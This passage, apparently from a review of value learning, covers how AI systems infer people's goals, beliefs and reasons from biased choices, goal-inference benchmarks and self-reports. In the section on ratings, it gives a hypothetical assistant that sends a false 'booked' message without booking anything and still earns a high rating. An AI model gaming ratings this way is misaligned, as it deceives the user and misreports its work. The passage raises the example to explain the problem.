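Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some simple navigation tasks violate the condition. Evans and colleagues' sophisticated walker seems to violate it too. He walks past the doughnut shop if doughnuts hardly tempt him, goes the long way round if they tempt him more, and walks straight to the shop if he really wants one, so the same route can mean that he likes doughnuts very little or very much.

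For particular biases, the model's error is at most proportional to the size of the bias. But if the person is wrong about what her actions lead to, the bound includes a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. This term is 100 when γ is 0.9 and 10,000 when γ is 0.99, so the guarantee is weak for people who plan far ahead.

In experiments, the error grew more gradually. Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a video game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer where the pad was. People tended to allow too little for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner's estimate of the pad's position steadily improved as the researchers moved its model of the players from near-optimal flying towards a copy of how people flew.

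This is encouraging, but the learner had to infer only one number, and each improved model was a mixture that included the right answer. Adding a plausible bias that the person doesn't have is a different kind of change, and it might not help.

### When mistakes reveal more

A person's mistakes can be more informative than perfect choices if the observer understands them. Suppose Miriam makes no random errors, and she books an appointment but misses it. If she had no bias, she would have kept it, and the observer would learn only that she values the protection at more than the 2-point effort of the trip. But if the observer knows that she gives effort three times its normal weight on the day she has to make it, they can infer from the booking that the protection is worth more than 2 points to her, and from her absence that it is worth less than 6. An observer who thought she had no bias would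 conclude from her absence that it is worth less than 2.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated biased agents in 20 small, randomly generated environments. The biases included short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. An observer who knew an agent's bias sometimes learned more about the agent's rewards than it would have from a perfectly rational agent. This happened at some strength of every kind of bias except one, which concerned how agents weigh gains and losses.

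They found the same in a driving simulation. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way however much she cared about speed, but one who planned only three steps ahead would go off the road to overtake if she cared enough. The observer had to identify the driver's reward function from four possibilities. The geometric average of the probability it gave the true one was 50% for the short-sighted driver, but only 25%, no better than guessing, for the one who planned further ahead.

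An observer can learn more from a biased person than from a rational one only if it models the bias precisely. In the random environments, assuming Boltzmann rationality when the agent had a systematic bias could be worse than keeping the prior. A rough model of the right bias can still be useful. An observer that knew the type of bias but not its strength often did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality, and even assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness helped.

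### Ratings from someone who sees only part of the result

False beliefs also distort what a system learns from ratings of its work. Suppose Miriam asks an assistant to book her flu shot, which is worth 10 points to her. She sees only the assistant's message when she rates its work. From experience, she thinks a message saying "booked" is true 90% of the time, so she gives it 9 points. She gives the same rating if the assistant sends the message without booking anything.

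A learner that assumes she knows the facts will infer that a reassuring message with no appointment is worth 9 points to her. An assistant trained on that reward could earn as much by sending the message alone as by booking the shot.

If the learner has correct information about what she saw and how far she trusted it, it can divide 9 by 0.9 and recover the 10 points. If it wrongly assumes that she trusts the message completely, it gets 9, and if it assumes that she gives the message a 60% chance of being true, it gets 15. Her ratings of this message can't show which estimate is right, because they depend only on the probability multiplied by the value, as in the example of Ann, Beth and their umbrellas.

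Even if the learner knew exactly what she believes, it might not be able to infer all her preferences from her ratings. Suppose the message never says whether the appointment is at the nearby clinic or the one across town. Her rating then reflects an average of the two, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If those odds never change, the learner can't tell how much she cares about the distance, however many ratings it collects. It would have to tell her which clinic it was, or find some other evidence.

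### People who don't plan to the end

Some mistakes happen because people stop thinking before they have a complete plan. The usual model, a Boltzmann planner, assumes that people evaluate every action fully and make errors only when choosing between them, so it can explain a single bad choice more easily than a whole strategy that was bound to fail.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model a person who plans a little, acts, and then plans again:

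1. The person has a goal and a random search budget, which is the number of possible states she will consider.
2. She searches from her present state, usually considering the most promising states first. Each state's score is the cost of reaching it plus a rough estimate of the cost from there to the goal.
3. When the budget runs out, she follows the partial plan to the last state she considered.
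4. If she reaches the end of the plan, or something unexpected happens, she starts a new search with a new budget.

The observer keeps several guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. It discards guesses that predict the wrong actions and extends a plan only when the person reaches the end of it, so it doesn't have to work out a complete solution for every possible goal.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this method with a Boltzmann model on four tasks. The Boltzmann calculation took too long to finish on the largest tasks, so they also ran a version that received the agent's whole path in advance to focus its calculations. The table gives the share of problems in which each method ranked the true goal first after half or three quarters of the path.

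| Task | Partial plans, half | Boltzmann with help, half | Partial plans, three quarters | Boltzmann with help, three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi journey | 56% | 44% | 67% | 86% |
| Keys and gems | 74% | 60% | 74% | 80% |
| Spelling with blocks | 84% | 80% | 91% | 96% |
| Computer intrusion | 87% | 100% | 87% | 100% |

The partial-plan method did better on three of the four tasks at the halfway point, but worse on all four later. It did far better than the version without help on every task except the taxi journey. Much of its advantage is therefore in computation. The comparison also favours the method somewhat, because its own model of planning generated the imperfect paths.

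The method also worked on paths from five real people, ranking the true goal first 79% of the time with keys and gems and 73% with blocks. But its accuracy fell from 87% to 43% when simulated agents stacking blocks used a cruder estimate of the distance to the goal than the observer assumed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute some of the drop to the agents' more erratic behaviour, which would be hard for any observer to interpret.

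A later version, in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), combines the two approaches. At each step, the person improves her estimates with a limited search, then chooses an action by the Boltzmann formula.

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds two more kinds of mistake. A person can take the wrong action by accident, or temporarily confuse her goal with a similar one. In one example, an agent trying to spell "pear" with lettered blocks stacks them as "paer". Most observers could tell that the agent meant "pear", but the Boltzmann model favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

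In another example, an agent wants a red gem behind two locked doors. It uses up a key on the first door instead of collecting the other two keys, then gets stuck at the second door. As soon as it opened the first door, human observers became confident that it wanted the red gem. The Boltzmann model switched its inference to a yellow gem that was still within reach. A system with that model would be least likely to recognise what someone wanted when she needed help.

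In two experiments with 16 scenes each, the full model's correlations with human judgements were 0.87 and 0.86, higher than any simpler version's. But simpler models did slightly better on some kinds of mistake, including accidental actions. When a planning mistake lasted only a step or two, the Boltzmann model could treat it as random noise without much harm.

People can also infer a goal without being able to explain the mistake. In 81% of cases with gems and 70% with blocks, participants noticed that something had gone wrong. But they recognized accidental actions as accidental only 20% of the time.

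A learner can try to infer how much a person plans instead of assuming it in advance. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) model a person as running a step-by-step reasoning procedure and stopping early. The learner infers both the person's goal and the stopping point. Under this model, people make more mistakes on problems that need more thought. For example, a chess player who stops early might never miss a checkmate in one move but often miss a checkmate that takes five.

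Jacob and colleagues tested the method on people's routes, their use of language and their chess moves. It matched or outperformed Boltzmann models on all three tasks. The inferred budgets also correlated with players' skill and the difficulty of the task, which suggests that they measure something real about how people think.

### Separating preferences from errors in language models

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) applies joint estimation to AI systems themselves. Three language models played games in which their own earnings could conflict with another player's earnings, equality or the environment. The researchers gave the models 24 different personas, such as one that cares only about the environment, so they knew which preferences each persona was meant to produce, though a model might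 not have adopted them.

Their method infers how much weight the player gives to each outcome, along with five features of its decision-making. These are how much it discounts the future, how often it looks only one step ahead, how reliably it picks the better option, how prone it is to repeat itself and how often it acts at random. If ω is the chance of looking only one step ahead and ε the chance of a random action, the probability of choosing *a* from *n* actions is:

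$$P(a)=(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\omega)\,p_{\text{full}}(a)+\omega\,p_{\text{one}}(a)\big]+\frac{\varepsilon}{n}$$

The other three features affect the two probabilities in the brackets.

The joint method predicted choices in new scenarios better than a model that inferred preferences but assumed nearly perfect planning. It also did better than a model that took preferences from the instructions and inferred only the errors. Inferring preferences and inferring errors therefore each improved prediction.

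Better prediction doesn't show that the method correctly separated preferences from errors. When the persona cared only about the environment, the average inferred weight on the environment was 0.88 in one game and 0.99 in another, but only 0.42 in a game about sharing a limited resource. The models may have followed the instructions less closely in that game, or the method may have counted errors as preferences. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that estimating both together doesn't guarantee a unique separation. Their priors also favour explanations with few errors, much like the learner in Shah and colleagues' experiments that started by assuming near-optimal behaviour.

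They did rule out poor planning as the explanation for another discrepancy. Without a persona, the models seemed to care about others as much as themselves in simple one-off choices, but almost entirely about themselves in the games. The models' choices were more self-interested than expected even in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan.

### Does a richer model reduce the error?

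A richer model helps when it includes the right bias, even roughly, but every added bias is another way to explain the same behaviour. Suppose Miriam's sister has no bias and misses most of her appointments because the protection is worth only 1.4 points to her. On the morning of an appointment, the sisters behave identically. A learner that assumes everyone counts same-day effort triple will infer that the protection is worth 5.4 points to the sister. It overestimates the value by as much as the learner that ignored Miriam's bias underestimated it, and an assistant relying on that estimate might keep sending a car the sister doesn't want.

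A learner that considers both explanations avoids both mistakes, but it can't tell which explanation is true from the mornings alone. The bookings can help because the bias doesn't affect them. Miriam books 97% of the time and her sister 35%, so four bookings in a row favour procrastination by about 56 to 1.

This is the best case for a richer model. The model should therefore keep the simpler explanation as a possibility and look for choices that the bias would affect differently, because assuming a bias can do as much damage as leaving it out. The conclusion also depends on which other explanations the modeller includes. If Miriam might be booking only because she finds it awkward to ignore the clinic's reminders, her bookings no longer settle the matter, and the learner would need to see whether she still books without a reminder.

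## How well do current AI systems infer goals, beliefs and motives?

Large language models are trained to predict text, including a vast number of descriptions of people and why they do things, so they may suggest explanations that a modeller missed, such as Miriam's awkwardness about ignoring the clinic. The simplest way to use one is to describe the situation and ask what the person wants or believes. A hybrid system instead uses the language model to build an inverse-planning model and estimate its probabilities, then calculates the answer with Bayes' rule.

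### Putting a language model inside an inverse planner

In 2023, Lance Ying and colleagues introduced an early hybrid called the neuro-symbolic inverse planning engine. Its language model mainly translated written descriptions of scenes into code, which an inverse planner used to infer a person's probable goals. The researchers still had to decide which mental states the planner would consider.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, automated that decision. Their system takes a story and a question, and chooses which mental variables and which moments of the story to include. It works as follows:

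1. A language model lists the states of the world, the actions and anything the characters say, in order.
2. It proposes the fewest mental variables that might answer the question, starting with only the last moment of the story.
3. It suggests a few possible values for each variable, and the program discards the very unlikely ones.
4. It estimates each probability that the calculation needs, such as how likely an action is for someone with a certain goal and belief. The program combines these by Bayes' rule.
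5. If the answer is too uncertain, the program adds another variable or an earlier moment and calculates again.

The program decides when to stop by giving each version of the model a score:

$$U=-H-0.02\,n$$

Here *n* is the number of mental variables, and *H* is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty. Entropy is zero when the program assigns all the probability to one answer and 0.693 when it splits the probability equally between two. The program stops when *U* is at least −0.693.

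In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts making a bouquet with them. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh. AutoToM starts with two variables, what Kavya observes and what she believes. It fails to work out whether she saw the damage, so it gives a 50% probability that she thinks the roses are fresh. This gives a score of −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733, which is too low.

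AutoToM then adds her goal, to make a beautiful bouquet, and takes her action into account. A florist with that goal probably wouldn't use roses she knew were damaged. The probability that she thinks they are fresh rises from 50% to 97%, almost entirely because of the language model's estimate of what a florist would do. The score rises to −0.195, and the program stops.

The score rises with the program's confidence, whether or not the answer is correct. With three variables and two possible answers, the program stops once it gives one answer a probability of about 67%. A model that leaves out an important motive can easily be that confident in a wrong answer, like the learner that didn't account for Miriam's procrastination. Zhang, Jin and colleagues acknowledge that AutoToM sometimes overlooks a relevant variable, and that the language model can misjudge probabilities when several hypotheses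 are similar.

### Results on stories and videos

The researchers tested AutoToM on five benchmarks, using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as its language model. They also asked GPT-4o the same questions directly.

| Benchmark | What the questions are about | GPT-4o alone | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | Where characters think an object is | 77% | 88% |
| BigToM | Beliefs and actions in everyday stories, such as Kavya's | 82% | 87% |
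| MMToM-QA | The goals and beliefs of someone searching a flat | 44% | 76% |
| MuMA-ToM | Social goals, and beliefs about other people's goals | 64% | 81% |
| Hi-ToM | Beliefs about other people's beliefs | 50% | 73% |

These scores are more useful for comparing the two methods than for judging today's models. In a later version of the paper, Zhang, Jin and colleagues report that AutoToM also outperforms large reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

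The program averaged 81% across the five benchmarks when it chose its own variables, compared with 83% when the researchers chose them. Making it use the same full POMDP every time reduced the average to 72%. The method takes a fair amount of computation, since it calls the language model about 30 times per question.

AutoToM did less well on the questions closest to value learning. On BigToM, it scored over 90% when predicting what a character would believe or do from what she saw. When inferring a belief from an action, as with Kavya, it scored 73% for true beliefs and 79% for false ones. On MMToM-QA, it scored 89% for beliefs but only 62% for goals.

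MMToM-QA has 600 questions about 134 videos of a simulated person looking for things in a flat. In one video, Mark has looked in the stove and four kitchen cabinets and is about to open the microwave. The question is whether he thinks there is a salmon in the microwave, assuming he wants one.

*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) describes a hybrid, built for this benchmark, that can use very large language models. The language model estimates how likely each action is under each explanation, as in AutoToM.

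Large models know a lot about the world, but they aren't very good at predicting what the simulated person will do next. The researchers therefore trained a small model on 1,000 other videos from the same household simulator, and used the change in its predictions to correct the large model's:

$$P(a)\propto P_{\text{large}}(a)\times\frac{P_{\text{small, trained}}(a)}{P_{\text{small, untrained}}(a)}$$

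For example, if training doubles the small model's probability that someone who wants wine will open the cabinet, the large model's probability also doubles before rescaling.

The table shows the results when the models and the human participants had only written descriptions of the scenes.

| | Beliefs | Goals | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91% | 74% | 83% |
| Hybrid with Llama 3.1 405B | 83% | 73% | 78% |
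| DeepSeek-R1, asked directly | 72% | 51% | 62% |
| o3-mini, asked directly | 64% | 47% | 56% |

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, two reasoning models from early 2025, did about as well on the goal questions as guessing between two answers. With both video and text, the hybrid scored 81% overall and people scored 93%.

Much of the hybrid's advantage on goals came from the small model's training. The same large model in the same planner scored 77% on goal questions with the small model's correction and 60% without it. The planner therefore needed a good model of how this particular simulated person behaves, as well as Bayes' rule. The hybrid still scored about 80% when the researchers moved the scenes to settings such as a medieval castle, but real people may search a kitchen in ways the simulator never produces.

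*Pragmatic Embodied Spoken Instruction Following in Human-Robot Collaboration with Theory of Mind* (2024) describes a hybrid system that has worked with a robot in a real kitchen. It interprets unclear spoken instructions by inferring what the speaker is trying to do. With this system, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash outperformed the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### What counts as a right answer

As in the experiments with human observers, the researchers invent the characters and usually offer a short list of goals or beliefs to choose from. The questions also often include part of the explanation. The question about Mark includes his goal, and the story about Kavya includes her wish to make a beautiful bouquet. A system can answer both correctly without working out why either character wants something, and the simulated Mark has no reason for wanting salmon.

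Questions can also be easier than they look. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four people watched someone move the cake, and knew that the others were watching, the answer is where the cake is now, even though the question seems to require four levels of reasoning.

In a check of existing benchmarks, You et al. found that only 2.5% of the four-level questions in Hi-ToM depended on a different event at each level. In 85% of the four-level questions, the right answer matched either the object's real location or the answer to a simpler question. A high score on Hi-ToM is therefore weak evidence that a system can keep track of nested beliefs.

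They then wrote 1,000 questions in which every level depends on a different event, and asked four 2026 models to answer directly. Average accuracy fell from 74% on questions with one level to 20% on those with four. The best model, GPT-6 Sol, fell from 92% to 33%. People scored about 9% on questions with four and five levels, though they saw only three stories and couldn't reread them.

You et al. also tested a hybrid called HopTrace. A language model reads the story once and records who learned what, and who knew that they had learned it. An ordinary program then looks up the answer in this record. The table shows GPT-6 Sol's accuracy on the half of the questions that used narratives rather than dialogues.

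| Levels of belief | GPT-6 Sol, reasoning step by step | GPT-6 Sol with HopTrace |
|---|---|---|
| One | 94% | 89% |
| Two | 58% | 70% |
| Three | 52% | 67% |
| Four | 42% | 76% |
| Five | 44% | 90% |

Separating the reading from the calculation can therefore still help a 2026 model, at least when the beliefs are complicated. However, HopTrace works out beliefs from what people saw and heard, and infers nothing from what they are trying to achieve, so it isn't an inverse planner.

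### From knowing a belief to predicting an action

An inverse planner has to predict how people's beliefs affect their actions. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models can do this, using 1,147 two-sentence stories in which somebody doesn't know an important fact. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till.

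Each story comes with three questions. Does Mary know about the mould? Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? If she pays, is that reasonable? Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it is reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99% | 64% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 74% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 98% | 58% | 10% |

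Llama's 10% is far worse than guessing, which suggests the model consistently makes the same mistake. It seems to judge Mary by what the reader knows rather than what she knows. Asking a model to reason step by step doesn't always prevent this. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying it. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would keep away because of the snake, although the neighbour had no way of knowing about it.

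A value-learning system that made this mistake would expect Mary to act on the mould, so if it saw her pay, it might conclude that she doesn't mind mouldy crisps.

Reminding a model of its own answer to the first question often helps. With a reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another 2024 model, improved from 67% to 97% at predicting behaviour and from 25% to 84% at judging it. Llama's judgements improved only from 10% to 26%. AutoToM gives its language model a similar reminder by asking how likely an action is for someone with a stated belief. This may partly explain why the hybrid does better than the same model on its own.

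In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested whether three fairly small models lack the ability to apply what they know about a character's mind, or have it and fail to use it. On SimpleToM, Llama 3.1 8B almost always recognised what the character knew, but correctly predicted what the character would do only 29% of the time. A reminder raised this to 63%, and a small amount of extra training on a related question with its answer raised it to 70%.

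The improvement didn't carry over reliably between tasks. When the researchers put the solved question in the prompt instead, the model's predictions of behaviour improved to 66%, but its judgements of whether the behaviour was reasonable fell from 26% to 14%. The scores also depend on the test procedure, since Gu and colleagues had reported 39% for behaviour and 55% for judgement from the same model without help.

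Larger models also have trouble acting on what they know about others. *EnactToM* is a benchmark of 300 tasks in a simulated house, where several agents have to cooperate although each has private information and can say only a limited amount. On the hardest tasks, seven frontier models answered 45% of direct questions about beliefs correctly, but none completed any task in all three attempts. Requiring three successes exaggerates the gap somewhat, but even on single attempts, the models completed only about 5% of the tasks. In 93% of the failures the researchers examined, the agents had coordinated badly, for example by not telling a partner something it needed to know. The tasks therefore test communication and planning as well as understanding of what others believe.

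### Guessing why a user prefers an answer

Developers often train chatbots on preference data. These data record which of two answers people preferred, but not why. Suppose someone asks what to eat tonight and prefers "Pizza!" to "Go eat steak". They might be vegetarian, or they might like enthusiasm or short answers. Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), who give this example in *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, asked language models to infer a persona, a one-sentence description of a user who would prefer a given answer.

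The personas were tested by asking GPT-4o which answer such a user would choose. With personas from the best model, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o picked the intended answer 91% of the time. GPT-4o's choices agreed with those of three PhD students 90% of the time.

A persona could explain a choice even if the person who made it had a different reason. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that many personas can explain the same preference, so they have no single correct persona to compare the models' answers with. The models could also explain the opposite choice. When Llama had to describe someone who would prefer the less popular answer, its accuracy was only 6 percentage points lower than for the more popular one.

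That helps serve people with unusual tastes, which was one of the researchers' aims. But if a model can find a convincing reason for either choice, sounding convincing is little evidence that a reason was the person's own.

Balepur and colleagues then used the personas to train a smaller model to tailor its answers. Eight people wrote 144 personas of their own and found that this model met the needs they had described better than a conventionally trained model did. These were real users, but they had told the system what they wanted, so the result doesn't show that it could have inferred their needs from their choices.

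*WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 famous people, because a persona can be checked against public information about them. GPT-4 predicted which answers each person would prefer, and human annotators agreed with it 78% of the time. The researchers then asked language models to infer a description of each person from these predicted preferences.

The descriptions contained little that was specific to the person being described. On a scale from 0 to 1, the word overlap between a small model's description and a good reference description of the same person was 0.23, compared with 0.22 when the reference described a random person from the set. GPT-4 did slightly better, with overlaps of 0.29 and 0.26. Word overlap is a crude measure, since a correct description may use different words, but the differences are very small.

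Even so, Tang and colleagues found that including inferred descriptions in training helped a model predict the preferred answers, especially on topics where people disagree. As with the Shanghai drivers, good predictions didn't require an accurate account of the person. The model was also predicting GPT-4's guesses about famous people, not choices those people had made.

Some newer work represents reasons as numbers instead of words. In *EpiPersona* (2026), a language model represents the rationale behind a user's choice as a vector, a list of numbers that it learns from data. This might be useful for prediction, but the user can't read the vector to check whether it captures their reason correctly.

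Neither Balepur and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues show that inferring a motive improves predictions of real users' choices. Researchers could test whether it does by comparing two systems that predict a person's later choices from the same earlier ones, only one of which first infers her motive. The later choices would have to include some where different motives lead to different actions, as when Miriam's employer drops its rule.

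## Can people tell an AI system their reasons?

If an assistant can't tell from Miriam's visits to the clinic whether she fears flu or her employer, it can ask her. Her answer is also behaviour, so the assistant still has to assume something about how her answers relate to her reasons. But it doesn't have to assume that she always tells the truth or always knows her own reasons.

### An explanation as evidence

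Let *r* be a person's reason, *c* her choices and *m* what she says about them. Bayes' rule then needs one more factor than it did for choices alone:

$$P(r\mid c,m)\propto P(r)\,P(c\mid r)\,P(m\mid r,c)$$

The last factor is the chance that someone with that reason who made those choices would give that answer. Suppose the observer starts with the same odds on Miriam's three possible reasons as before, and thinks people tend to say "flu" because it sounds sensible. Suppose also that someone who goes only because of her employer says "flu" 40% of the time and admits the truth 50% of the time.

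| Her real reason | Before she answers | Chance she says "flu" | If she says "flu" | Chance she says "my employer" | If she says "my employer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of flu | 60% | 0.8 | 75% | 0.1 | 27% |
| Employer's rule | 30% | 0.4 | 19% | 0.5 | 68% |
| Pleasing her partner | 10% | 0.4 | 6% | 0.1 | 5% |

Her visit alone couldn't change the odds between her possible reasons, but the answer "flu" does, even though it is unreliable. Fear of flu was six times as likely as the partner to be her reason, and it is now twelve times as likely. The answer "my employer" would be stronger evidence, because few people would say it unless it were true.

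Asking Miriam again adds little. If she says "flu" out of habit, she will repeat it, and a learner that treated five repetitions as independent evidence would multiply the odds by 32 instead of 2. If she were equally likely to say "flu" whatever her reason, her answer would provide no evidence about that reason. Some psychologists think people's explanations are often nearly that uninformative.

### How well do people know their own reasons?

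*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In one study (described in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare), passers-by judged articles of clothing laid out in a row and heavily favoured the rightmost one, whichever it was. They gave other reasons for their preference, and nobody mentioned the article's position. When the researchers asked about position, nearly everyone denied that it had any effect.

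In one version of the study, shoppers chose among identical pairs of stockings, so the chosen pair can't have had better fabric. But *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who take this study to discredit introspection are wrong about what introspection should be able to reveal. The position of the stockings was a cause of the choice, not a reason for it. A shopper who didn't notice its effect could still know that he likes soft fabric, and be wrong only in thinking that softness explained this choice.

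Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested more directly whether people would explain a choice they hadn't made. Participants looked at pairs of photographs and chose the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87% of the switches went unnoticed at the time, and 70% were still undetected after the experiment. Some participants praised features that only the rejected face had.

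This effect is called choice blindness. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that earlier comparisons found no significant difference between explanations for switched faces and genuine ones in features such as certainty, specificity and emotion. A learner therefore can't judge whether to believe an explanation by how confident or detailed it sounds.

The participants may have had some idea of what they had chosen. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* measured their pupils and found signs that people register some switches without reporting them. Choosing between strangers' faces is also an unusually hard test, since there may be little to say about why one is more attractive. Someone who has rented a flat near her mother's is unlikely to mistake a flat in another city for the one she chose and give reasons for preferring it.

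Recent evidence on more ordinary choices is much more favourable. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen and nearby traffic. Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices.

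Each participant's correlation across the nine attributes averaged 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a study where people chose between real films and then had to watch a trailer for one of them. About half the participants in the studies of homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without those participants, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82.

People might learn their own weights by watching their choices, as anyone else could. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observers for accuracy. The observers' correlations were lower than the participants' own by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So people seem to know something about their weights that isn't visible in their choices, although this knowledge could come from memory of past decisions rather than direct introspection.

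The result surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the experiment to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for homes. The highest prediction was 0.80, made by only three of them. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* reviews older work and puts the typical correlation between reported and revealed weights at 0.40 to 0.70.

Participants were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes, for instance whether they had compared exact sizes or only noted which home was bigger. Between 35% and 47% described their method correctly, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. Only 40% had used the full weighted sum that many earlier studies assumed, which may be one reason those studies found less self-knowledge.

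These findings conflict with Nisbett and Wilson's less than they seem to, because the participants saw every attribute that could matter in a table and only had to say how much each one counted. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had to think of the influence themselves, and they were unlikely to consider the true one. An AI system would therefore do better to ask Miriam how much the needle, the trip and the risk of flu each mattered to her than to ask an open "why?", provided its list includes the real reason.

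Morris and colleagues also warn that real choices are rarely laid out in tables, and that people may be less accurate, or less candid, about choices that reflect badly on them. Their study doesn't cover further ends or beliefs either. A participant can know that she cares a lot about size, but the study didn't check whether she knew what she wanted the space for. And because the study judges reports by whether they match choices, it can't directly show that reports are accurate when the choices fit more than one reason, which is when a learner most needs them.

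### Reasons given as justifications

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people give reasons mainly to justify themselves and persuade others, and that they think of many of their reasons for a decision after making it. On this view, Miriam says "flu" because it is a good answer to give, and her answer shows what she thinks other people will accept.

A stated reason could still be worth knowing even if it didn't cause the choice. Suppose the shopper with the stockings asks an assistant to buy him some more. He said he chose his pair for its softness, but its position on the right swayed him. The assistant should look for soft fabric and ignore position, because he would disown the position effect if he learned of it and would probably be happy to have his next pair chosen for softness. Tan and colleagues provide some support for this when they argue that an assistant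 should live up to the ideal of a good assistant and not simply match its user's preferences. If preferences come from reasons and values, the ones a person endorses seem a better guide than where a product happened to be on the shelf.

But people also give justifications they don't want anyone to act on. If Miriam says "flu" only to avoid admitting that her employer makes her go, an assistant that believed her would keep booking shots after the rule ended. The corrupt minister who defends her sugar tax on health grounds would not want an adviser to find a tax that improved health more but left out her husband's company. A learner should follow a justification when the person would accept being held to it even where it leads to a new conclusion. To predict what the person will do, the learner still needs to know the reason that actually motivates them.

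### Interviews about values

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) set out to collect reasons people stand by. They asked a representative sample of 500 Americans what a chatbot should consider when it answers a difficult question. In one of the three questions, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do.

GPT-4 conducted the interviews. If someone began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it asked what good thing the rule protected, when the person had lived by it, or what someone they admired would pay attention to. It then discarded considerations that were only a means to something else. In the researchers' example, a person choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend looks for one that is open and allows an intimate conversation, but only the intimacy expresses a value. The result is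 a "values card", a short list of what the person attends to and cares about for its own sake.

To combine the cards, GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether the person in each story had become wiser. When a majority agreed, the program drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The arrows formed a "moral graph" with 85 values and 100 links. A ranking method originally designed for web pages then picked the winning value for each context, ranking a value higher when other well-supported values pointed to it.

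About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and a similar share thought their value had ended up in a fair place. They also rated the process higher than an earlier method in which people vote on short written principles. Klingefjord and colleagues planned to have people or a language model score a chatbot's replies by how well they fit the winning card, and then train on the scores. They didn't train a model for the study, so they couldn't compare the results with those from ordinary preference labels.

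The interviews also aren't evidence of why anyone did anything, because GPT-4 asks people what ought to matter. The method deliberately leaves out means and linking beliefs, so a card for Miriam might include caring for her health but not her belief that the vaccine works. GPT-4 also writes the stories, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people's judgements.

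### Explanations attached to comparisons

Asking for a reason each time somebody compares two options takes less work. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators compared pairs of chatbot replies and wrote down why they preferred one. The researchers then trained a language model on 6,766 of these comparisons, either to write the justification and then name the better reply, or only to name the better reply.

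The model trained on justifications scored 88.1 on RewardBench, a standard test of how often a model picks the better of two replies, while the one trained on verdicts alone scored 90.0. Conventional reward models, trained on the same comparisons to score each reply, did better than both. Wang and colleagues suggest that models are better at working out for themselves why a reply is better than people are at explaining it.

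The effect of the justifications varied by subject, which the overall score doesn't show. They helped slightly on difficult general conversation (82.2 against 80.0), which is closest to what the annotators had judged, but lowered the score on mathematics and coding (84.9 against 90.9). Wang and colleagues caution that their dataset was small and free-form, and that more structured explanations might work better.

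Other researchers have had more success with explanations that no person gave. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, showed a language model two replies and the preferred one, and asked it to explain the preference. They then trained a chatbot to favour the preferred reply and also to reproduce the explanation. In simplified form, training minimises:

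$$-\log P(\text{preference})-\lambda\log P(\text{explanation}\mid\text{preference})$$

where λ sets how much the explanation counts. On one dataset, this chatbot needed about 3,000 comparisons to beat an untuned version 60% of the time, while ordinary training needed about 9,000. The content of the explanations mattered. When Just and colleagues shuffled them so that each belonged to some other pair, the resulting chatbot won less than 1% of its contests against the one with the original explanations.

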